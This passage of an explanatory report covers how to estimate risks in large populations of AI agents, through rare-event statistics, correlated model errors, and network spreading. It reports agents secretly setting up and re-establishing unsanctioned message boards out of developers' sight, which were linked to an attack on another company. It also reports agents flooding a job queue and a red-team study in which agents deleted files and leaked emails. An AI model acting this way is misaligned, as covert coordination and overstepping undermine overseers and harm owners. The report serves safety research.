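The incident also shows that the formula misleads when it is applied to the wrong event. Nearly all of the participants, about 1,200 of 30,000 agents, joined something that another agent had started, so the chance of seeing a founder matters more than the chance of seeing a participant. The formula gives a 30-agent run a 71 per cent chance of including at least one participant, but this assumes that each agent decided independently to take part. Even if a founder had appeared among the 30, a 4 per cent participation rate would have given it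 about one companion, which researchers could easily have dismissed as a curiosity.

Researchers could instead create a board themselves and measure how readily agents join it. But this test, like the experiment with three agents on one server, would not show how often the situation arises on its own.

The 0.1 per cent figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single founding. At 95 per cent confidence, one observed event is compatible with an expected number between 0.025 and 5.6. For 30,000 agents, that means a founding rate between one in 1.2 million and one in 5,400, a more than 200-fold range. Investigators also chose these experiments because a board had grown in them, so including similar experiments where none grew would lower the estimate.

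Other evidence suggests that one founder is an undercount. METR notes that agents had set up a different board about five hours before the main one. OpenAI has said that agents had used unsanctioned boards in training since May. Anderson adds that OpenAI cleared the original board without detecting it, and that agents later re-established it. Once a popular board exists, agents that might have founded their own can join it instead, and so are not counted as founders. Experience from earlier training may also have made agents more likely to found boards, in which case the foundings were not independent.

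The rate probably depended on the tasks as well. According to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*, 198 of the 989 tasks had never been solved by any model before the incident, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 50 times as likely as any other to be discussed. Using only solvable tasks is a natural choice for a well-designed test, but a laboratory that did so could have run far more than 30 agents and still seen nothing.

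### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Researchers have developed several ways to estimate how often a language model fails without waiting for the failure to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a query which produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another try. They call the probability of this the query's elicitation probability. It can be measured by sampling many answers to the same query or, for one specific answer, calculated directly from the model. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

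1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula with a different probability for each trial. Most of the risk often comes from a few queries with high probabilities, and a small test may contain none of them. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

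Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

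The forecasts were fairly good. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. However, they never tested an extrapolation of more than a thousandfold, and going from 50,000 laboratory interactions to one day of the example deployment is a 2,000-fold step.

The method also assumes that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same source. This assumption is less secure when agents interact, because they write part of each other's input. Before the evening of 8 July, no agent had read a message from the main board, and five days later about 1,200 had. A test set from 7 July would have contained none of those messages, so its ten worst cases could have been a poor guide to later failures.

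Measuring an elicitation probability for a whole group also takes a lot of computation. Researchers would have to return every agent to the same state and rerun the group hundreds or thousands of times to get just one of the ten points on the line.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

With importance sampling, researchers draw answers from an altered model that fails more often than the original. To correct for this, they weight each failure by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

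Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in a million tries and the altered model once in ten. The harmful answers from the altered model then have an average weight of 1/100,000. If 1,000 answers from the altered model include 100 harmful ones, their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original model's rate of one in a million. Sampling the original model directly would take about a million answers to find one harmful one.

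Choosing the altered model is the difficult part. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates an unsafe version by changing the model's internal activity as it writes. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, instead adjust the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their most easily checked setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. Their experiments used two small models, with a fixed prompt and no other agents.

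Importance sampling works only if the altered model can produce every kind of failure that matters. If it often produces one kind but almost never another, the estimate will usually be too low. Very occasionally, the estimate will be far too high because a failure of the rarely sampled kind appears and receives an enormous weight.

Long outputs make the weights unstable, because an answer's weight is a product over all its tokens. If the altered model makes each of 1,000 tokens 1 per cent more likely, it makes the whole answer about 21,000 times as likely. Over 10,000 tokens, the factor exceeds 10⁴³. Small differences between long runs can therefore give them very unequal weights, so that one or two runs determine nearly all of the estimate.

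A population produces far more text than a single answer, but only text from the agents that researchers alter affects the importance weight. Unaltered agents respond to any given message with the same probabilities as before, so their text cancels out. Importance sampling could therefore work fairly well for a failure that one unusual agent can start, such as the founding of a board. It would work much less well for a failure that requires dozens of agents to behave a little oddly at once, because the weight would then include everything those agents wrote.

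### Splitting runs into stages

Splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. If a run must pass through several stages before it fails, the probability of failure is

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where each factor is the chance of reaching the next stage from the one before. Four stages with a chance of 1 in 100 each give a total of one in 100 million. Researchers could start 1,000 runs, save the ten or so that reach the first stage, and make 1,000 copies from them to continue towards the second. The whole estimate would take about 4,000 partial runs, although copies of the same run share a history and so provide less information than separate ones.

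*Weighted Ensemble*, a method Liu and colleagues adapted from physical simulations, doesn't need fixed stages. It pauses a set of partly written answers at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies answers in the sparse groups, drops some from the crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

For example, 100 partial answers start with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them begin to look dangerous. The method replaces those two with 50 continuations that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. It reduces the other 98 to 50, which keeps the total at 100. If five of the dangerous continuations end in a harmful answer and none of the others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2 per cent.

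Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average, whatever measure of danger the researchers use. But with a poor measure, individual estimates are unreliable, because the method copies the wrong answers and may miss the failure in almost every attempt. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a related method that chooses the stages from the scores it observes, but researchers must still decide what to score.

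In a population of agents, the stages leading to a failure may be obvious only in hindsight. In the July incident, the stages might have been that an agent got stuck, looked for other agents, left a message and received a reply. Researchers who were not already worried about secret message boards would have had little reason to treat a message as progress towards an attack on another company.

Each copy also has to restart from exactly the same point. The method in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026), which applies splitting to simulated networks, saves everything the simulator needs to continue from each stage. For AI agents, that would include every memory, file and unfinished message. Researchers can save all of this in a closed simulation, but they cannot reset a live website or undo the effects of an agent's email that someone has already read.

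Real use can still provide evidence about the early stages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Counting such near misses across all of a developer's experiments would probably have given a better estimate of the founding rate than any 30-agent run, without requiring an attack to happen first.

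## Identical agents and mixed populations

Most laboratory populations run on one base model, so when one agent makes a mistake, the others are likely to make it too. Deployed agents run on models from several developers and should be more varied. The difference is probably smaller than the number of developers suggests, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

### Why copies behave alike

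A language model turns its input into probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software around it picks one option at random according to those probabilities. Two copies with the same input have the same probabilities, so at first only chance can separate them. They move further apart when something else differs:

- Base model: training gives each model its own knowledge, habits and blind spots.
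- Instructions: prompts can set different tasks, rules or roles.
- Memory: agents that have dealt with different people and problems bring different records to the next decision.
- Tools: an agent with web search may catch an error that an agent without it repeats.
- Principal's interests: a buyer's agent and a seller's agent push for different prices even if they are copies.

When these factors are the same or similar, agents often make the same choice even when they have a huge number of options. In the Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though nobody had suggested a subject. When researchers asked each agent in another group to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws images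 by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Anthropic also uses similarity to explain why agents flooded a job queue with 2.4 million requests. But every agent had a reason to send requests faster than the others, and agents from different developers would have had the same reason. Without a mixed group for comparison, it is unclear how much the shared base model contributed. The branch name is clearer evidence of similarity's effect, because the agents gained nothing by choosing the same one.

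### The effective number of agents

Statisticians have a standard way to work out how many independent agents a group of similar ones is worth. If *N* is the number of agents and *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two agents (0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they always err together), the effective number is

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The formula comes from the variance of the agents' average error. If each agent's error has variance *σ*², the average error of *N* independent agents has variance *σ*²/*N*. A correlation of *r* between agents' errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)*r*. The effective number is the number of independent agents whose average error would have the same variance.

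A million agents whose errors correlate at 0.1 count as about ten independent agents. No group with this correlation can count as more than ten, because the formula approaches 1/*r* as *N* grows. A hundred such agents already count as 9.2, so a laboratory loses little here by running a hundred agents instead of a million, provided that its agents are as varied as the deployed ones. If the errors of the laboratory's agents correlate at 0.5, they count as two independent agents at most.

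The effective number does not measure how many agents will fail at once. Suppose each agent errs on 1 per cent of tasks and a million agents face the same task. When one agent errs, on average about 10,000 others will also err if errors are independent, and about 109,000 if the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.1.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Asking one model the same question repeatedly adds very little independent information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the correlation between ten ratings by the same model ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and prompt, so the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

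Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and those people disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But when Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions with similar levels of human disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.06, so this kind of shared difficulty explains little of the original correlation.

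Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied far more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On one, with 349 models, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people who erred would probably also agree more often than by chance.

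Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. This pattern is more worrying than the average because, if it continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but have a larger share of them in common.

The evidence from open-ended questions is weaker. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 requests with no single right answer and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. When the same model answered a request 50 times, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82.

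These scores look high partly because all the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that even pairs of answers with clearly different ideas score about 0.7. A smaller effect remains, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. But that is also an old and common human metaphor, and neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

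### What happens when researchers mix models

Experiments that compare single-model and mixed groups have produced different results on how much mixing helps. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) had groups of up to 16 agents vote on test questions. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let groups of up to 30 debate and estimated the largest effective number a group could reach. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) measured how varied agents' messages remained late in a run.

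| Study and measure | One model | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: best accuracy of a voting group, average of seven tests | 65.5% | 71.5% |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna: highest effective number, hard multiple-choice questions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna: highest effective number, mathematics | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*: late variety of messages | 0.219 to 0.405 | 0.249 |

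In the voting experiment, four agents running different models did better than 16 agents running the same one. However, the models were small, and the single-model score is an average over three models, so a group running only the best of the three might have scored closer to the mixed group.

The effective numbers in the debate experiment are based on how often agents give the same answer, right or wrong. Agents that were all correct would count as one agent, so a low number is not always a bad sign. The experiment does show that interaction makes agents more alike. On the mathematics questions, 30 copies that only rechecked their own work counted as about six agents, but 30 that debated counted as fewer than two. Correlations measured on isolated models may therefore underestimate those in a population whose members talk to each other.

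Mixing models also left some serious failures in place. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) had four agents repeatedly review code that another agent wrote. The reviews cut security flaws by up to half overall, but certain flaws, such as unsafe web redirects, became more common in the code that reviewers considered ready to use. This also happened when the writer and the reviewers ran on different models. In a hiring task, the researchers told one evaluator to favour stereotypical candidates for two rounds. Its bias spread to the other evaluators and persisted after they removed the instruction, even when every evaluator ran on a different model.

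*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports that across 208 runs, agents in mixed groups developed more varied behaviour than agents in single-model groups. Both findings can be true, because agents may take different parts in a discussion and still overlook the same flaw. Mixing models seems to make a group's behaviour more varied, but researchers can't assume it removes any particular shared error.

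### Why personas are a poor substitute

An easier way to add variety is to give copies of one model different personas, such as an expert mathematician and a careful logician. But a persona only adds text to the input, so the copies still have the same knowledge and much the same weaknesses.

Personas can change agents' writing style more than their accuracy. On a set of science questions, Yang and colleagues found that personas increased the measured variety of the agents' reasoning by 12 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for different base models. But personas raised the accuracy of voting by only 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for different models. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which characters built on the same model felt noticeably different to talk to but gave substantially the same advice.

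Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of personas in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They wrote 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as each persona. They then estimated how many independent dimensions the answers varied along. The estimate was 14.4 for a sample of real people and between 4.6 and 7.3 for seven of the models. For the eighth it was 22.3, but most of that model's answers were unlike those of any real person in the sample. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly narrowed the gap between models and people.

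More detailed personas may not help either. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) found that adding attributes often made behaviour less varied. Pushing a model harder to stay in character can produce caricatures, according to *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025). In the questionnaire study, the models that followed their personas most closely exaggerated the differences between personality types far beyond what is typical of people.

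Personas can still help. Combining them with different base models raised the best voting accuracy in the table from 71.5 to 76.9 per cent. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes an automated search for sets of personas that behave differently from one another. The search raised the share of known failure types that the personas exposed from 62 to 77 per cent on one test task and from 69 to 79 per cent on another. The researchers had to optimise for variety and then check the results, which supports Wu and colleagues' advice to measure variety in agents' behaviour rather than their profiles.

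Instructions that change an agent's goal have a much stronger effect than those that change its character. The three Claude copies that fought over one server differed mainly in the programming language they had to use, and that difference was enough to start the conflict.

### What a uniform group exaggerates and hides

Simulations that use copies of one agent can overstate how often agents in a mixed population would make errors at the same time. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the agents settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered everyone's rewards. Copies may also collude unusually easily because they all judge the same choice to be best, as when identical sellers with identical costs match each other's prices.

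Exploitation is easier to miss in a uniform group because it often depends on one agent being more trusting than another. Anthropic tested such trust by having an agent choose routes from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent was not warned about the lies but could detect them by comparing reports. When the scout lied more often, accuracy stayed near 85 per cent with Mythos 5 but fell to 62 per cent with the Sonnet models. In a mixed population, misleading agents could exploit the more trusting models. A group of identical honest agents would not reveal this weakness, however trusting they were.

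Once a uniform group has settled on a single convention, its members can't clash over conventions, but members of a mixed population can, since groups running different models sometimes settled on different words in the naming game. If a share *s* of a population follows one convention and the rest follow another, random pairs will clash with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), which is 50 per cent for an even split and 18 per cent for a 90–10 split. Agents may learn to agree if they meet repeatedly, but not if they meet only once.

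Agents can also misunderstand each other without noticing. Reid and colleagues list misread messages and endless conversational loops among the failures that can occur even inside one organisation, and note that agents from different organisations may lack a shared communication protocol. *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?* (2026) built five personas from Moltbook posts and had them debate. Three stated the same position, but their reasoning differed so much that they would not have acted compatibly. Because the differences came from the personas, the experiment does not show whether different base models make such misunderstandings more common.

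### How varied are deployed agents?

The variety of deployed agents depends partly on how usage is divided among base models. User counts are a poor measure of this division, because one customer may run thousands of agents and another none. But even exact usage shares might matter less than how strongly different models' errors correlate.

Suppose four models run 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of all agents. The chance that two random agents share a base model is the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.30. If errors correlate at 0.7 between copies and at 0.39 between different models, the average correlation is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.39, or about 0.48. The whole population then counts as about 2.1 independent agents. Spreading usage evenly over a thousand models would raise that only to about 2.6, unless the new models' errors were less correlated.

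These correlations come from tests that asked every model the same questions. Deployed agents mostly work on different tasks with different information, so their errors are probably much less correlated on an ordinary day. The correlation would rise if many agents read the same false news story or visited the same malicious web page. An average over ordinary days would therefore understate the risk in these situations, where a shared weakness matters most.

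A variety of models across the ecosystem may also do little to protect agents that mostly interact with copies of themselves. All the agents on Microsoft's internal platform ran on GPT models, so a weakness common to those models could have affected every agent there, even if other companies used different models.

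## Who interacts with whom

Agents with a common weakness fail together only if the trigger, such as a false story or a malicious instruction, reaches each of them. How far the trigger spreads depends on the interaction network. In laboratory populations, researchers choose this network and usually keep it simple.

### Laboratory and deployed networks

A network consists of agents and the links between them. A link can stand for any kind of contact, such as a message, a comment or a file that both agents use. An agent's degree is its number of links, and a hub is an agent with far more links than most. An agent's clustering is the fraction of pairs of its contacts that are linked to each other. If an agent has four contacts, they form six pairs, and if three of those pairs are linked, the agent's clustering is 0.5.

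Three patterns are common in laboratory populations:

- Random pairs: any agent can meet any other, as in most naming games, and nobody has lasting contacts.
- One shared chat: every agent reads every other, as in the AI Village, so all agents have the same degree and there are no hubs.
- Fixed teams: a coordinator deals with each worker separately (a star), or each agent hands its work to the next (a chain). According to *From Spark to Fire* (2026), the agent frameworks CrewAI and LangGraph use stars, while LangChain and MetaGPT use chains.

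Deployed agents interact in less regular ways. On a platform with a feed, a ranking program selects the posts that thousands of agents see, which also reduces the computation needed to model those agents. Agents that never exchange a message may use the same tool or code repository. A popular booking or payment service may interact with a large share of all agents, making it a much bigger hub than any coordinator in a laboratory simulation.

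### The spreading threshold

Suppose an agent picks up an error or a harmful message, like the one that circulated among six agents on Microsoft's platform. It passes the error on for a while and then recovers, perhaps because its principal corrects it, but it can pick the error up again later. Epidemiologists use the same model for infections that leave no immunity.

The spreading rate, *λ*, is the average number of times an affected agent passes the error along any one link before it recovers. The error persists only if *λ* is above a threshold. If the links are random apart from the agents' degrees, the threshold is roughly

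*λ*_c = ⟨*k*⟩ / ⟨*k*²⟩

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨*k*²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees.

The number of links is squared because an agent with 100 links is ten times as likely to receive the error as an agent with ten links, and then has ten times as many links through which to pass it on. An agent at the end of a randomly chosen link therefore has ⟨*k*²⟩/⟨*k*⟩ links on average, and the error spreads if *λ* times that number is above one.

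With random links and a mean degree of 6, most agents have close to six links. The mean squared degree is 6² + 6 = 42, so the threshold is 6/42, or about 0.14. If hubs raise the mean squared degree to 600 while the mean stays at 6, the threshold falls to 0.01. In a population of 10,000, ten agents with about 750 links each are enough to do this. An error with a spreading rate of 0.05 would die out in the random network but persist in the one with hubs, even though agents average six links in both.

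### Why a small sample lacks the largest hubs

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani (2001), in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, showed that the threshold for an infection to persist can vanish as a hub-heavy network grows. They wanted to explain why computer viruses persisted at low levels for months, even though antivirus software was usually available within days or weeks. They simulated networks of 1,000 to 8.5 million computers, in which each new computer linked to three existing ones, favoring those that already had many links. As the networks grew, the mean degree stayed at about 6, but the largest hubs gained more links, which raised the mean squared degree. In a large enough network, an infection could persist at any spreading rate above zero.

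An infection can persist without reaching many members. Their approximate formula for the infected share, 2e^(−1/(3*λ*)), gives about 7 per cent when *λ* is 0.1 and 0.25 per cent when it is 0.05.

Real networks are finite, so their threshold is always above zero. *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks* (2002) calculates how the threshold shrinks as a network grows. The table uses the paper's formulas to give rough figures for networks with a mean degree of 6. The number of agents with degree *k* falls as *k*⁻³ in the network with moderate hubs and as *k*^−2.5 in the one with strong hubs.

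| Network | Largest degree, 1,000 agents | Largest degree, 1 million agents | Threshold, 1,000 agents | Threshold, 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links | 15 | 21 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Moderate hubs | 95 | 3,000 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Strong hubs | 200 | 20,000 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

A laboratory population of 50 cannot contain such hubs, because no agent in it can have more than 49 links. Sampling from a real network would not solve the problem. A random sample of 50 agents from the population of 10,000 described above would have a 5 per cent chance of including any of its ten hubs. If it did include one, it would contain only about four of that hub's 750 contacts.

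A small group can also exaggerate how easily an error spreads. When 50 agents share one chat, each has 49 links, so the threshold is 1/49, or about 0.02. This is far below the 0.14 for a large random network in which agents have six contacts each, but twice the 0.01 for the network with hubs. The same experiment could therefore overstate the danger for a deployment that resembles the random network and understate it for one with hubs.

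### The network on Moltbook

Comments on Moltbook rarely lead to conversations. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) measured the depth of comments in the platform's first 3.5 days, where a comment on a post has depth 1 and a reply to that comment has depth 2. The mean depth was 1.07 and the maximum was 5. Threads on Reddit, a similar forum for people, commonly reach depth 10 or more when a conversation develops.

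*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same over 40 days. In 85.6 per cent of threads, no comment received a reply. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the researchers' program missed some of the deeper replies. Thread starters took part in only 8.6 per cent of their own threads, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent on Reddit.

Attention is extremely concentrated. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found that the top 1 per cent of accounts received 97 per cent of all upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all accounts have equal shares and close to 1 if one account has everything, was 0.992 for upvotes received and 0.601 for posts written.

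The number of links per agent also varies widely. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mapped comments and replies among 22,021 agents and found a median degree of 5, a mean of 19 and a maximum of 16,879. The most connected agent alone raises the mean squared degree to at least 12,900, which would put the spreading threshold below 0.0015, compared with 0.05 for a random network with the same mean degree.

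This calculation probably overstates the danger, because it assumes that a hub is as easy to reach as it is influential. Price and colleagues found that the most active commenter had written to 3,473 other agents, while the most popular author had heard from only 423. None of the 20 most central commenters was among the 20 most central authors. If the agents that reach many others seldom read what those others write, hubs lower the threshold much less than the calculation suggests.

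Estimates of reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions, differ almost twentyfold:

| Study | Period | What counts as a link | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Comment on a post or reply to a comment | 19.7% |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | Up to 4 February | Comment on a post or reply to a comment | 12.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Interaction directed at another agent | 3.3% |
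| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Comment on a post only | 1.0% |

How the studies define a link could explain most of the gap between the highest and lowest figures. Holtz's network contains 6,899 pairs of agents that responded to each other, and his data include about 8,000 replies to comments. If most of those replies were post authors answering commenters, a study that leaves out replies would lose nearly all the mutual pairs. Price and colleagues also had at most 100 comments per post, so they missed links around the most popular posts.

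Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their reciprocity rate of 3.3 per cent with 30 to 60 per cent in human online communities and 22 per cent on Twitter. But the Twitter figure measures mutual follows rather than mutual replies, and Holtz's figure for Moltbook is close to 22 per cent. The shallow threads are stronger evidence than the low reciprocity that agents behave differently from people.

Measured clustering also depends on how it is averaged. Holtz reports clustering of 0.470 when every agent counts equally and 0.043 when every pair of contacts counts equally. The second figure is lower because hubs have by far the most pairs of contacts, and most of their contacts don't interact with each other. A typical agent may receive the same error repeatedly from several contacts that also interact with each other. A hub can spread the error to many agents that are otherwise unconnected.

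Moltbook looks almost like one shared chat under an even looser definition, which links all agents that have posted in the same community. Using this definition, Price and colleagues found about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or roughly 6,300 per agent. Linking agents by comments gave an average of only about 15. The best definition depends on what is spreading. A malicious instruction in a post can affect every agent that reads it, including those that never comment, so networks based on comments miss many possible routes. The public data do not show which agents read which posts.

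### Changing the network but not the agents

It is difficult to isolate the effect of the network, because researchers have to place the same agents in different networks without changing anything else. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), five agents vote in some networks and one agent makes the final decision in others, so the decision rule changes along with the network. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) places the same 25 agents in three networks, but each agent reads 24 others in one network and only about six or seven in the other two. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) avoids this problem in eight of its ten networks by giving each of 100 agents 19 links, but this also means that those eight networks have no hubs, which are agents with far more links than the rest.

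Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, did include hubs. They placed 1,000 Mistral 7B agents in three networks and had a few of them share a political post. The other agents saw how many of their contacts had shared it and decided whether to share it too. Three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to reach half the population in the hub-heavy network than in the other two. The fourth, about gun rights, spread most easily in a sparse random network where agents had an average of two contacts. Agents with few contacts were unusually ready to share that post after seeing a single contact do so.

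In the same experiment, an agent shared a post at most 1 per cent of the time when two of its ten contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. The proportion of contacts is the same in both cases, so researchers who tested agents with only ten contacts would greatly underestimate how readily the same agents spread posts on a busy platform. The result also means that the simple epidemic model is only a rough guide, since it assumes that each contact has a separate, constant chance of passing something on.

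Hubs can also make it easier for a minority to overturn an established convention. Passaro and colleagues ran the naming game using recorded choices from four models, and added agents that always used the losing word. In their most hub-heavy network of 10,000 agents, the median share of these agents needed to convert everyone else was 3 per cent when they occupied the hubs, 16 per cent when they occupied random positions, and 35 per cent when they had the fewest links. A test that pairs agents at random cannot show this difference, because no position is better than any other.

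A simulation that lets any agent meet any other can make a population look more robust than it would be if each agent had only a few fixed contacts. For Phi-4, overturning the favoured word took 29 per cent of agents when anyone could meet anyone, but 13 per cent when each agent had four fixed contacts. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with 24 and 31 per cent respectively.

The network changed which word usually won in only two of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, both with GPT-4o. With four fixed contacts per agent, "he" replaced "she" as the usual winner, winning 71 per cent of runs with 1,000 agents and every run with 100,000. Fixed contacts also allowed Llama agents to agree on "old" or "young", which they had failed to do in large groups paired at random. When the researchers kept each agent's number of links but reshuffled its contacts before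 every interaction, the Llama agents again failed to agree. Their agreement therefore depended on lasting contacts, which a laboratory population paired at random lacks.

Two studies of factual errors are consistent with the epidemic model. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), false statements from central agents spread faster and further than those from peripheral agents, which often stayed contained. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) estimated that each false claim led to 1.21 further ones in a hub-heavy network, compared with 1.08 across all the patterns tested. But that network had only six agents, so a hub could have at most five contacts. Hubs could have a much stronger effect in a large population.

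The model or its instructions can still matter more than the network. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) reports that networks with shorter paths between agents raised a group's total earnings but made no difference to its earnings in the final round. Adding one sentence to the prompt changed group earnings more than three times as much as the choice of network did. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026), the share of agents that adopted a norm ranged from almost none to almost all across 22 models tested under identical conditions. The software around the agents seems to matter as well. *From Spark to Fire* reports a final attack success rate of 42 per cent in CrewAI and 99.7 per cent in LangGraph, although both use a star network. So an accurate copy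 of a deployed network would not be enough to predict how an error spreads if the agents in it were different.

### Links through shared infrastructure

Maps of messages and comments leave out connections through shared infrastructure. Many agents reach Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs continuously on a user's computer. Every 30 minutes, each agent fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the number of posts per day halved after Moltbook redesigned this file in March 2026. The server is in effect a hub linked to all of these agents, including those that never comment on each other's posts.

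The risk from a shared resource depends on whether agents can only read it or also change it. A mistake in Moltbook's file could affect every agent that fetches it, but agents cannot pass errors to each other through it. They can do so through a code store or shared folder that they can write to.

Such a resource can connect agents that their developers meant to keep apart, as the shared directory did for Anthropic's mathematics agents and the message board did for OpenAI's. A network drawn from their assigned tasks would have shown no links to or from any of these agents. Developers could find some of these hidden links before deployment by listing every file, service and account that more than one agent can change.

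## What changes when people are missing

Maps of the contacts between agents leave out the people who own, use and attack them, and so do most laboratory populations. A simulation without these people can look safer or more dangerous than deployment, because some of them would have caused failures and others would have stopped failures.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* describes an unusual laboratory population in which people took part. In February 2026, researchers set up six agents with OpenClaw, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, persistent memory, email and access to the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

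People started nearly all the failures. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash wiped its owner's local email set-up, but the email survived on the provider's server. Another researcher claimed to be short of time and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him. An attacker used the owner's display name in a new private channel and got Ash to delete its own memory files.

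A few problems arose between agents, although a person had usually created the situation. After a researcher asked Ash to compare notes with an agent called Flux, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code. Ash also shared, without being asked, a set of rules that an attacker could edit from outside. Two other agents reassured each other that an email was fraudulent, but both had checked with the same Discord account that, according to the email, had been stolen. Contact between agents could also help, as when one agent warned another that a researcher's requests for files looked like manipulation, and the second agreed to stop complying.

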